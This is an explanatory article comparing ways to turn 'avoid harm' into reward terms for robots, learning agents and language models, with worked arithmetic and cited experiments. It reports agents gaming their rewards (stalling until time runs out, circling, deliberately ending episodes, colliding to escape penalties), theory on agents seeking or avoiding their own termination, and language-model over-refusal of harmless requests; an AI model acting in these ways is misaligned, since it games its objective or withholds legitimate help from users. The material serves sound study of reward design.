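# Penalizing nearness to harm versus rewarding distance from it

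## What does it mean to penalize nearness to harm or to reward distance from it?

Designers steer robots, learning agents and language models with objectives, which are numerical quantities that a planner or a training procedure tries to increase or decrease. A wish such as "do not hurt anyone" has no effect on such a system until somebody turns it into a number. The designer can penalize the system for being near harm or reward it for being far away. These two terms can produce quite different behaviour, even though they mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. Two penalties can also produce quite different behaviour when they differ only in how far from the harm they begin.

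Suppose a warehouse robot must carry a box to a shelf while a person works beside it. The instruction "keep away from the person" could reasonably mean a 20-point penalty for touching the person, or a small penalty that starts when the robot comes within a quarter of a metre. It could also mean a reward of one point per step for every metre of separation, a speed limit that falls as the robot gets closer, or a cap on the average number of touches per delivery.

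### States, rewards and clearance

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The definitions here follow *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). A state describes the world at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. An action is what the robot does next, such as a velocity command, and a policy is the rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Each step yields a reward, a single number, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total. A discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An episode is one run, from the start to a delivery,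 a crash or a time limit.

The harm set contains the states or outputs to avoid, here every position in which the robot touches the person. Clearance, written d, is the distance from the robot to the edge of that set. For a round obstacle, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, subtract a minimum distance from the distance to the obstacle's centre, so that clearance is zero at the edge and negative inside. The designer chooses the minimum distance. If the harm set includes half a metre of empty floor around the person, it already contains a margin before the designer adds any penalty to the objective.

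A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest and how steeply it rises. For a single variable such as clearance, it is the slope. Slope matters because a term with the same value at five centimetres and at five metres cannot favour either distance, except through the chance that a slip or sensor error ends in contact.

### The forms

A contact penalty applies to each step inside the harm set and nowhere else. It assigns zero penalty to a path that passes one centimetre from the person's elbow, just as it does to a path on the far side of the aisle.

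A local penalty applies within a fixed radius of a person and grows as the robot gets closer. Outside that radius the penalty is zero, so the robot can cross the rest of the warehouse as if the person were not there.

A distance bonus is a reward that keeps growing as the agent gets farther from harm, however far away it already is. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated aircraft in an "escape mode" receive this kind of reward at every time step for staying far from their opponents.

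*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) describes the log barrier, one of two kinds of barrier, as a classical tool of constrained optimization. A log barrier adds a penalty of −η ln d, where d is the distance from harm and η is a weight. The penalty rises to infinity as d falls to zero, so no finite amount of time saved can make up for contact.

A control barrier function instead limits how fast the robot may approach. In the simplest version, clearance may shrink no faster than a constant α times its current value. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the person at one metre per second from a metre away, but only at ten centimetres per second from ten centimetres away.

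A Lagrangian constraint limits expected cost, say to one touch per thousand deliveries. Training multiplies the cost by a weight, called the multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

A refusal-tuning loss is used to train a language model to decline harmful requests. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each word of a written refusal, summed over the words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which training lowers this loss on a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers.

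| Form | Where it has slope | Is it bounded? | When the system pays or earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty | Nowhere; the cost jumps at the edge of the harm set | Yes, per step | On steps inside the harm set |
| Local penalty | Inside the chosen radius | Some formulas stay finite at contact, others go to infinity | On steps inside the radius |
| Distance bonus | At every clearance | Not if it is proportional to distance; some versions level off | On every step |
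| Log barrier | At every clearance, steeply near the edge and faintly far away | No | On every step |
| Control barrier function | None in the reward; it rules out actions | It involves no payment | Never; it acts when the intended action would break the approach limit |
| Lagrangian constraint | Wherever the underlying cost has slope | The cost usually is; the multiplier need not be | Whenever the cost arises, at a price that training sets |
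| Refusal-tuning loss | On the probability of the refusal, fading as that nears 1 | Never below zero, but with no upper limit | During training only |

The rows overlap more than the table suggests. Local penalties in particular vary a good deal. *HEIGHT* (2024), which trains a robot to move among people, gives 20 points for reaching the goal, takes away 20 for a collision, and charges d − 0.25 when the nearest person or obstacle is within a quarter of a metre. The local charge therefore never exceeds a quarter of a point per step: ten steps at five centimetres cost two points, a tenth of the price of a collision. (Inside the zone this charge also replaces the ordinary reward for progress toward the goal, so the real price of lingering is somewhat higher.)

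Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, uses a curved penalty for a simulated robot arm that must reach past two pillars. The penalty is 1.5 times the square of (0.08 − d)/0.08, where d is the distance to a pillar in metres, and it falls smoothly to zero at eight centimetres. At the pillar's surface it reaches 1.5 per step, well above the same reward's 0.2 penalty for contact. The roboticist Oussama Khatib's older repulsive potential, as Singletary and colleagues present it, grows with the square of (1/d − 1/d₀) inside a radius d₀ and is zero outside. This local penalty is also a barrier, because it becomes infinite at the obstacle.

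A log barrier penalizes nearness but also slightly rewards distance, unless the designer cuts it off at some radius. With clearance d in metres, the cost −η ln d is zero at one metre and negative beyond, so it becomes a reward. Its slope has magnitude η/d, which is a hundred times steeper at one centimetre than at one metre but never reaches zero. Designers sometimes also limit the penalty close to obstacles. The drone reward in *Flow-Aided Flight Through Dynamic Clutters From Point To Motion* (2025) uses the logarithm of measured distance but stops it at −5, so that extreme values near an obstacle do not dominate the total. This is sensible for training, but it removes the unlimited growth in penalty that made the function a barrier.

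A Lagrangian constraint takes its shape from the cost the designer chooses. The multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the "price" of violating the constraint, scales that cost without changing what it measures. If the cost is a collision indicator, as Hao notes it typically is, the constraint is a contact penalty with a learned weight, and clearance outside the obstacle does not affect it. A log barrier on expected cost has the same limitation. *CSPO* (2026) describes one such method, interior-point policy optimization, in which the penalty becomes infinite as the policy's expected cost reaches its limit. With a collision indicator, that limit applies to the expected number of collisions, so the robot may still pass very close to a person on any given trip.

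Control barrier functions are an exception because they are usually applied outside the reward. Singletary and colleagues describe a filter that replaces the robot's intended velocity with the nearest velocity that respects the approach limit. If the intended velocity already respects the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. A penalty, by contrast, acts on the robot anywhere inside the penalty's radius, even when the robot is already moving away.

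Timing has its own column because a reward or penalty given on every step adds up over an episode, so its sign can matter when episodes end early. Whether a distance bonus is a mistake depends on the harm. An aircraft being pursued may well be safer with every extra kilometre, but the warehouse robot gains nothing by moving from ten metres away to thirty.

### What stands in for distance in a language model

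A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its harm set consists of answers, such as working instructions for making a poison. There is no direct way to measure how far a harmless answer is from a dangerous one, so researchers use three substitutes for clearance.

One measure of a language model's nearness to harm is the probability that it gives a harmful answer. This probability describes how often harm will occur, whereas a distance in metres describes where a system is now. A robot two metres from a person is not touching anyone, but a model that gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.001 will give it about once in a thousand attempts. The probability is also hard to compute, because the same dangerous content can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Lu and colleagues track something easier to compute, the total probability that the model assigns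 to a fixed set of refusals. This total omits refusals that are not on the list, and a low total does not mean that the answer would be harmful, because for most requests a model that doesn't refuse simply gives ordinary help.

A harmfulness score comes closer in form to clearance. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, define clearance as a threshold minus the output of a toxicity classifier, a separate model that rates text. Like the robot's clearance, this is zero at the threshold and positive on the safe side, and the mathematics of barriers carries over. But it is measured in the classifier's units, and they say that their guarantees concern the score and an idealized model, not the behaviour of a deployed one. Their method also needs a smooth classifier. If the original is not smooth, they substitute an approximation and reduce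 the guaranteed margin by the maximum possible difference between the two. They have no similar correction for the difference between the classifier's score and actual harm.

A classifier that reports a probability between 0 and 1 also flattens out once it is nearly certain, so a small change to the text barely moves the score deep inside the safe or the harmful region. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that works on learned features instead of coordinates. It replaces a classifier with a signed, unbounded function because that function's gradients do not vanish. The labels used to train a classifier may also be coarse. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn a safe region from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes to produce each token. Their labels apply to whole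 responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including an innocuous opening phrase. They therefore make their guarantees conditional on the learned boundary capturing the intended property.

The remaining substitute is how close the network's internal representation of a request is to those of requests known to be harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares a request's hidden states with those of the phrases left in harmful training requests after the openly harmful words are removed. Lu and colleagues use gradients to measure how strongly a training step on one request would change the model's answer to another. By either measure, a request can be similar to harmful ones without being harmful. The similarity also depends on the layer at which it is measured. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026)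 plots harmful requests and harmless but risky-looking ones at different layers of one model. The two groups are separate at an intermediate layer and increasingly overlap in deeper layers.

Distances measured in metres can also be wrong or incomplete. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that was meant to sense its surroundings out to eight metres, but its laser sensor was too unreliable at that range. Hao's clearance covers only the tip of the arm, and only horizontally. Still, a centimetre is the same length everywhere in the room, and an engineer can check such errors with a tape measure.

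### The failures

Skimming the hazard means passing along the edge of the harm set with almost no clearance. Hao explains that a contact penalty leads to skimming because it is constant outside the obstacle while each step adds its own penalty, so the path with the lowest total penalty hugs the surface. A skimming robot may touch no one in training and still hit the first person who is slightly broader than expected.

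Excessive conservatism is the opposite error, giving up useful performance for caution that adds little or no safety. In *Milo*, smaller settings of the reward for obstacles in the safety zones around the robot and its handler gave "more aggressive and dangerous" policies, and larger settings gave "skittish" ones. Some caution is worth the lost performance, so whether a long detour is too conservative also depends on what risk it removed.

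A robot freezes when it stops or makes no progress because every way forward looks too risky. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) calls this the freezing robot problem and explains that once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates all forward paths as unsafe, although a feasible path typically exists. Stopping is not necessarily safe. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport robot that stopped among pedestrians, who could not tell whether to wait or go, and then started moving again just as they began to walk around it.

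Flight is continued movement away from harm after more distance has stopped making the system safer. The warehouse robot in flight would leave the shelf, the aisle and eventually the building. The literature has no settled term for this. The closest is probably "phobic avoidance", which *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes in a simulated grid world. There, a penalty learned from bad experience outweighs everything else nearby, so the agent takes long detours even when safe routes are available. That agent is still heading for its goal, but an agent in flight may not be.

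Over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful request. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. A harmless request with alarming wording like this is a seemingly harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues define the category slightly differently, as harmless requests that models are likely to reject by mistake. Under their definition, whether a request belongs depends on the models as well as the wording, so a request can leave the category once models learn to answer it.

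## Is a distance bonus just a nearness penalty with the sign changed?

Within a fixed radius, a distance bonus and a nearness penalty can differ only by a constant. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a bonus of 0.1d per step, where d is its clearance from the person in metres. The alternative, a penalty of 0.1(2 − d) per step within two metres of the person, is equivalent to a reward of 0.1d − 0.2. Within that radius, both terms give the robot 0.001 more per step for each extra centimetre of clearance, and the bonus is always 0.2 higher.

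The slopes also differ beyond two metres, where the penalty stays at zero but the bonus keeps rising by 0.1 per metre, so only the bonus rewards the robot for retreating further.

If episodes never end, the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. With discount factor γ, an extra 0.2 per step adds 0.2/(1 − γ) to every policy's total, which is 20 when γ is 0.99. The ranking also stays the same if every episode lasts the same number of steps. But many episodes end when the robot reaches a goal or crashes. In an episode of T steps, the constant adds only 0.2(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This amount grows with T, so the constant rewards the robot for not ending the episode.

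### A goal beside the hazard

Suppose the robot starts two metres from the person, with a wall behind it, and must reach the shelf right beside the person. Reaching the shelf gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The trip takes 20 steps, during which clearance shrinks evenly to almost nothing, and discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the reward to 8.2.

| Reward term | Wait at two metres forever | Go to the shelf |
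|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1d | 20 | 10.2 |
| Penalty of 0.1(2 − d) | 0 | 6.5 |

Under the bonus, waiting earns 0.2 per step and the trip earns only about 2.0 on top of the goal, so the best policy never delivers the box. Under the penalty, waiting earns nothing and the trip incurs a penalty of about 1.7, so the robot delivers. The constant alone causes this reversal, because it adds 20 to an endless wait but only 3.6 to a 20-step trip. The designer would have to raise the goal's value above 22 to make delivery worthwhile under the bonus.

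A time limit doesn't fix this. If the robot can observe the clock, its best plan under the bonus is to stand by the wall until 20 steps remain and then go.

If the designer removes the wall, the robot can earn even more by leaving, since standing ten metres away earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. Capping the bonus at two metres would remove the robot's reason to leave, but it would still have a reason to wait. Also subtracting 0.2 per step would remove both reasons and make the bonus identical to the local penalty.

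The penalty has its own failure, though. Suppose the robot is stuck in a crowded aisle, half a metre from the nearest person, with no way out and no goal in reach. It loses 0.15 per step, or a discounted total of 15 over an endless episode. If a collision carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, the best policy is to hit somebody immediately.

### What the theory says about ending an episode

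Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this asymmetry in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their theorems concern an idealized agent, AIμ, that has a perfect model of how its environment responds to every action and chooses the action with the largest expected total reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. They show that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

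If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, but if they are all bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. This is because death has value zero, which is worse than a positive value and better than a negative one. The proofs assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

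These theorems don't cover an action that has a one in ten chance of killing the agent, or a goal that gives a reward of 10 as the episode ends. In those cases the designer has to calculate the expected rewards. The theorems also depend on death's reward staying at zero when the other rewards shift. If the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward along with all the others, the agent's preference for or against dying doesn't change. An agent that has to learn its environment behaves differently. Martin and colleagues show that for AIXI, the learning counterpart of AIμ, the estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero even if the true risk does not, because it only observes histories in which it survived.

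### Survival bias and termination bias

Practical learning algorithms are much cruder than AIμ, but they usually share its assumption that nothing of value follows the end of an episode. Much of the experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D and is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

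Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much the sign alone can contribute. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 at every step, so the first formula's reward was always 0.69 and carried no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A researcher who saw only the score might have credited the imitation method for that result.

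The same positive formula failed completely on two simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the arm had to reach a block or push it next to another as quickly as possible. The agent had 600 human demonstrations to learn from. A three-state example in the paper explains the failure. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while another agent goes back once before finishing. At a discount of 0.99, the detour earns more unless the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last. With a fully trained discriminator, it would be about 63%.

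Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, distinguish survival bias, in which positive rewards lead an agent to prolong an episode, from termination bias, in which negative rewards lead it to end the episode as quickly as possible. They show that survival bias arises if each expert step gives a fixed reward, any other step gives none, and the discount factor exceeds 0.618, as it usually does in practice. An agent that alternates between the two kinds of step forever then gets more total discounted reward than the expert.

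They then tested on five small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert demonstrations. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal or the time limit. The other three also have bad endings. In GoToDoor, any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, which ends the episode. In DistShift, either the goal or a patch of lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs.

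| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, trained discriminator | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, trained discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign, trained discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With positive rewards, agents in every environment let episodes run until the time limit. With a constant negative reward, they solved Empty perfectly without learning anything from the expert, since reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalties. In GoToDoor, they tended to open the nearest door. (Jena and colleagues give the success rate there as 0.25 in their text, the rate expected by chance, but 0.38 in their table.) Three training runs are too few to read much into the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but the gap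 between the positive and negative rows is clear.

The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. It penalizes steps the expert would not have taken, so a loop no longer earns a net reward. Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which was to learn a value for the state after the episode ends. Jena and colleagues' version of that method had a success rate of only 0.26 in GoToDoor. They suggest that it fails to distinguish a good ending from a bad one.

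Users of these methods may not know which way their implementation is biased. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tiny tests in which an agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns a reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Across 15 runs, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 test and did worse than random in the −1 test. A third GAIL implementation had the opposite bias.

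*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) tests the effect of the constant more cleanly, by changing it without changing the task. The agent must keep a simulated double pendulum upright. The usual reward is always positive, and subtracting 10 makes it always negative. With 12 random seeds and 2,000 training episodes each, the average score (on the original scale) was 8,662 with the positive reward and 35.5 with the negative one. With a second learning algorithm, the score fell from 5,501 to 35.6. Kobayashi explains that the algorithm assigned zero to everything after a fall, which was better than the negative rewards for continuing to balance.

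The same thing happened on a physical robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. Its reward for swinging was always negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew too much current. Over three trials, the standard method learned to trigger that cut-off as fast as possible. The sign of the reward mattered because the standard method assigns a value of zero to what follows termination. Kobayashi's remedy leaves the reward unchanged and lowers that estimated value. With that change, the pendulum with negative rewards scored 8,132.

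A positive constant can help when every early ending is a failure. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, ten runs each, and left the bonus out when they scored the result. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. With a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it tended to fall forward. They tested only one walker and one algorithm, and three settings are too few to locate the best value, but the results show that a constant can be too small or too large.

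### The same constant in recent work

Researchers were still working around this bias in 2025 and 2026. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) discusses how to reward a system for choosing ventilator settings. One of its rewards depends on ventilator-free days, an outcome known only at the end. Giving such a reward at every step would typically favour longer episodes, which here means more time on the ventilator. This one avoids the problem because it falls to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length. A reward for survival doesn't shrink in the same way, and the paper describes it as unsuitable to be given at each step.

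*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) added constants of ±1, ±3 and ±5 to the reward of an agent that tunes a search algorithm while it runs. Positive constants failed completely on problems larger than size 50, whereas −3 worked well at size 100. The paper treats the negative shift as an aid to exploration. If a run ends when the search finds the optimum, as is usual for this kind of problem, a positive constant would also reward the agent for taking longer. Both explanations may be right, and the results do not distinguish between them.

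In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) present a method in which a safety violation lowers a continuation probability, which reduces the credit for that step and all later ones. They prove that adding a constant κ to the reward adds exactly κ times the probability of survival to the normalized objective, with survival judged at a randomly drawn time. A designer who turns an effort cost f into a reward of 1 − f therefore adds an incentive to survive, perhaps without meaning to. This form of reward lets Milosevic and colleagues train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles without a separately adjusted multiplier.

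### Rewarding changes in distance

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to use distance as guidance without these side effects. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode that starts in s₀, the discounted extras are

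[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving a total of γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) when the episode ends. In an episode that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. In both cases, the total depends only on where the robot started, so it gives no policy an advantage over another.

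Suppose the warehouse robot's potential equals its clearance in metres. It earns 0.485 by backing away from 1 metre to 1.5 metres and loses 0.51 by coming back. Standing still at 2 metres loses 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of −2 over an endless wait. The distance terms on the way to the shelf also total −2, so delivery beats waiting by 8.2, the same margin as with no distance term. The robot also gains nothing overall by retreating to 10 metres, because it earns a reward on the way out but then loses 0.1 per step while it stays there.

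A constant bonus fits the same scheme, because adding c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For a bonus of 0.2 at a discount of 0.99, that potential is −20. Setting the terminal potential to zero then requires an extra reward of 20 on arrival at the shelf, which equals what the robot gives up by not waiting. The plain bonus omits that extra reward. Kobayashi, citing Ng and colleagues, remarks that an offset should in theory leave the best policy unchanged, but this holds only if the designer also adjusts the value of ending the episode.

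Müller and Kudenko also apply the zero rule to time limits. If training cuts an episode off after 100 steps with the robot ten metres away, and nobody sets the final potential to zero, the robot keeps an extra 3.7 in reward, which is a small distance bonus at the end of the episode.

Shaping can speed up learning because the agent gets feedback on each move instead of waiting for a distant goal. Many algorithms store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start with the potential added. Shaping is in effect an initial estimate of future reward, which the agent can correct through experience.

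Even an accurate potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as the potential, which ought to be ideal guidance. Agents whose Q-values started at zero learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based terms. But these terms were much less sensitive to their weights than ordinary shaping terms, which may matter more than speed to a designer who has to tune the weights by hand.

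The guarantee also limits what potential-based shaping can do for safety. If the rest of the reward contains only a contact penalty, the best policy passes just clear of the person, with or without shaping. Shaping may help the robot learn to avoid collisions sooner, but any extra margin has to come from another term. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. But a designer who wants more clearance than the original reward would produce needs to change which policy is best.

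### Circling, stalling and flight

In the classic failure of a distance reward, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not punish it for moving away. The cyclist went round in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their 1998 account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper.

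Klassen reduces the problem to a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent can collect more reward by going back and forth enough times than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back, as a potential requires, returns the total for the two moves to −2, its value before the bonus was added. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar hazard for a robot soccer player, whose accumulated rewards for getting the ball may exceed the reward for scoring.

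In the experiments above, Jena and colleagues' agents stalled until time ran out, and Reda and colleagues' walker balanced on the spot. Constant or learned rewards caused this stalling, and the bicycle was rewarded for approaching a goal. None of these agents was rewarded for its distance from a hazard. The experiments support the prediction that the warehouse robot would wait by the wall, but only the arithmetic supports the prediction that it would leave the building. Penalties can also cause long detours, as one did with the "phobic avoidance" in Howard's grid world.

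## How much clearance does each form ask for?

Suppose the warehouse robot has to pass the person and can choose its clearance d at the closest point. A wider path is longer, so let each metre of clearance subtract k from the robot's score. The designer's term favours a wider path, and the best clearance is the one that gives the highest total score. Where the penalty is smooth, one more centimetre at the best clearance reduces the penalty by as much as the longer path lowers the score.

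Once the robot is outside the harm set, moving farther away doesn't reduce a contact penalty, so the best clearance is zero. Doubling the penalty doesn't change the best clearance if the penalty was already large enough to keep the robot from going straight through the set.

A local penalty of w(1 − d/D)², which falls from w at contact to zero at the radius D, gives a total cost of

kd + w(1 − d/D)²

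Its slope is k − (2w/D)(1 − d/D), and setting this to zero gives

d = D(1 − kD/2w)

This holds when 2w is larger than kD. Otherwise a detour loses more than it gains even at the edge of the harm set, so the robot skims that edge. With k = 1, D = 0.5 m and w = 1, the best clearance is 0.375 m. Doubling w raises it to 0.4375 m. Each further doubling halves the remaining gap to D, so the clearance never exceeds the radius the designer chose.

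Widening the radius D increases the clearance only until D = w/k, and then reduces it. With w still at 1, a radius of 1 m gives a clearance of 0.5 m, a radius of 1.5 m gives 0.375 m, and a radius of 2 m gives zero. A wider radius spreads the same total penalty over a longer distance, so the slope is gentler and the detour cost outweighs the reduction in penalty at a smaller clearance. A designer who widens the radius beyond w/k as a precaution, without also raising the weight, therefore makes the robot pass closer.

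The best clearance also depends on the shape of the penalty. A straight-line penalty w(1 − d/D), the shape *HEIGHT* uses near people, has a constant slope of w/D inside the radius, so the best clearance is D if w/D exceeds k and zero otherwise.

A distance bonus of bd is also all-or-nothing, but it has no radius. The robot minimizes (k − b)d, so it skims if b is below k and goes as far away as the room allows if b is above k. With a log barrier, the robot minimizes kd − μ ln d. The slope, k − μ/d, is zero at d = μ/k, so the best clearance is μ/k, which doubles whenever μ doubles. Under a hard limit d ≥ δ, which a control barrier function can enforce, the robot keeps a clearance of exactly δ because any more only adds to the detour.

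| Form | Best clearance | Example with k = 1 | Weight doubled | Detour cost doubled instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local penalty, w = 1, D = 0.5 m | D(1 − kD/2w) | 0.375 m | 0.4375 m | 0.25 m |
| Distance bonus, b = 0.75 | 0 or the farthest point | 0 | The farthest point | 0 |
| Log barrier, μ = 0.375 | μ/k | 0.375 m | 0.75 m | 0.19 m |
| Hard limit, δ = 0.375 m | δ | 0.375 m | 0.75 m (δ doubled) | 0.375 m |

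The last column matters in practice because designers rarely know k, which depends on the step cost, the discount factor and the layout of the room. Only the hard limit gives a positive clearance that doesn't depend on k.

The zero clearance for a contact penalty assumes that the robot knows exactly where the person is. Suppose instead that the person may shift towards the robot by any amount between 0 and e, all equally likely. The chance of contact is then 1 − d/e, and the expected penalty is P(1 − d/e), which is a straight-line local penalty with radius e. Once P exceeds ke, the best clearance is e, so the contact penalty produces a margin equal to the largest possible shift. Raising P further does not widen it.

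### A robot arm and two pillars it cannot see

Hao's penalty for the simulated arm has the quadratic shape derived above, with D at 80 mm and w at 1.5. The arm had to move its tip to a goal beyond the two pillars, each 30 mm in radius, and every straight line from the start to a goal passed through at least one of them. The policy received the tip's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars, which drifted at random by up to 15 mm either way. Their average positions were the same in every episode, so the policy could learn from the rewards roughly where they stood. It could not learn that they might become thicker, because their radius never changed during training.

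Touching a pillar carried a penalty of 0.2 per step and did not stop the arm. Every step also carried a penalty of 0.05 plus the remaining distance to the goal, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 5. Hao trained 30 policies with the local penalty and 30 without it, each from a different random seed, and tested each one on 50 goals at six pillar radii. An episode counted as a safe success if the tip reached the goal without touching a pillar.

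| Pillar radius | Safe success with the local penalty | Safe success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 22.8% |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

At the training radius the difference is not statistically significant, so a designer who tested only there would have seen little reason to add the penalty. But policies with the penalty already kept 47.9 mm from the pillars on average at their closest point, compared with 9.6 mm for policies without it. No policy could observe the pillars, so each followed the same path however thick they were, and every millimetre added to the radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. Policies with the penalty still had an average of 22.9 mm of clearance at the largest radius, while the average clearance without it was gone by a radius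 of about 40 mm.

Without the local penalty, policies still collided even when they could see the pillars. In an experiment with 20 seeds, Hao added the pillars' positions and the current clearance to the observations. Policies without the penalty collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest, while those with it collided in at most 1.2%. Hao suggests that contact reduced the reward so little that a detour wasn't worthwhile even when the policy could see the obstacle, but did not test this.

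The obvious alternative is to penalize contact more heavily. Hao trained ten policies with a contact penalty of 5 and ten with a penalty of 10, which are 25 and 50 times the default of 0.2.

| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success at 55 mm | Policies with at least 50% safe success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Contact penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
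| Contact penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Contact penalty 0.2 plus local penalty | 47.9 mm | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

Even at a pillar's surface, the local penalty is well below either of the larger contact penalties, so its advantage cannot come from penalizing contact more heavily. The result for a contact penalty of 10 is harder to interpret, as it did widen the average margin and cut collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%, though unevenly across the ten policies. The drift of the pillars may explain this, because it extends the effect of a contact penalty somewhat beyond the surface. If so, larger penalties would add little, since the drift never exceeds 15 mm, but Hao tested no penalty above 10.

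### Checking the formula

Hao also varied the radius and the weight of the local penalty one at a time, with ten seeds per setting, so the formula can be compared with data. The detour cost k is unknown here because the arm accumulates penalties and step costs over a whole path. Fitting k to the default setting gives about 0.0157 per millimetre, and the formula then predicts the other five clearances.

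| Radius D | Weight w | Predicted clearance | Measured clearance | Path length | Safe success at 55 mm |
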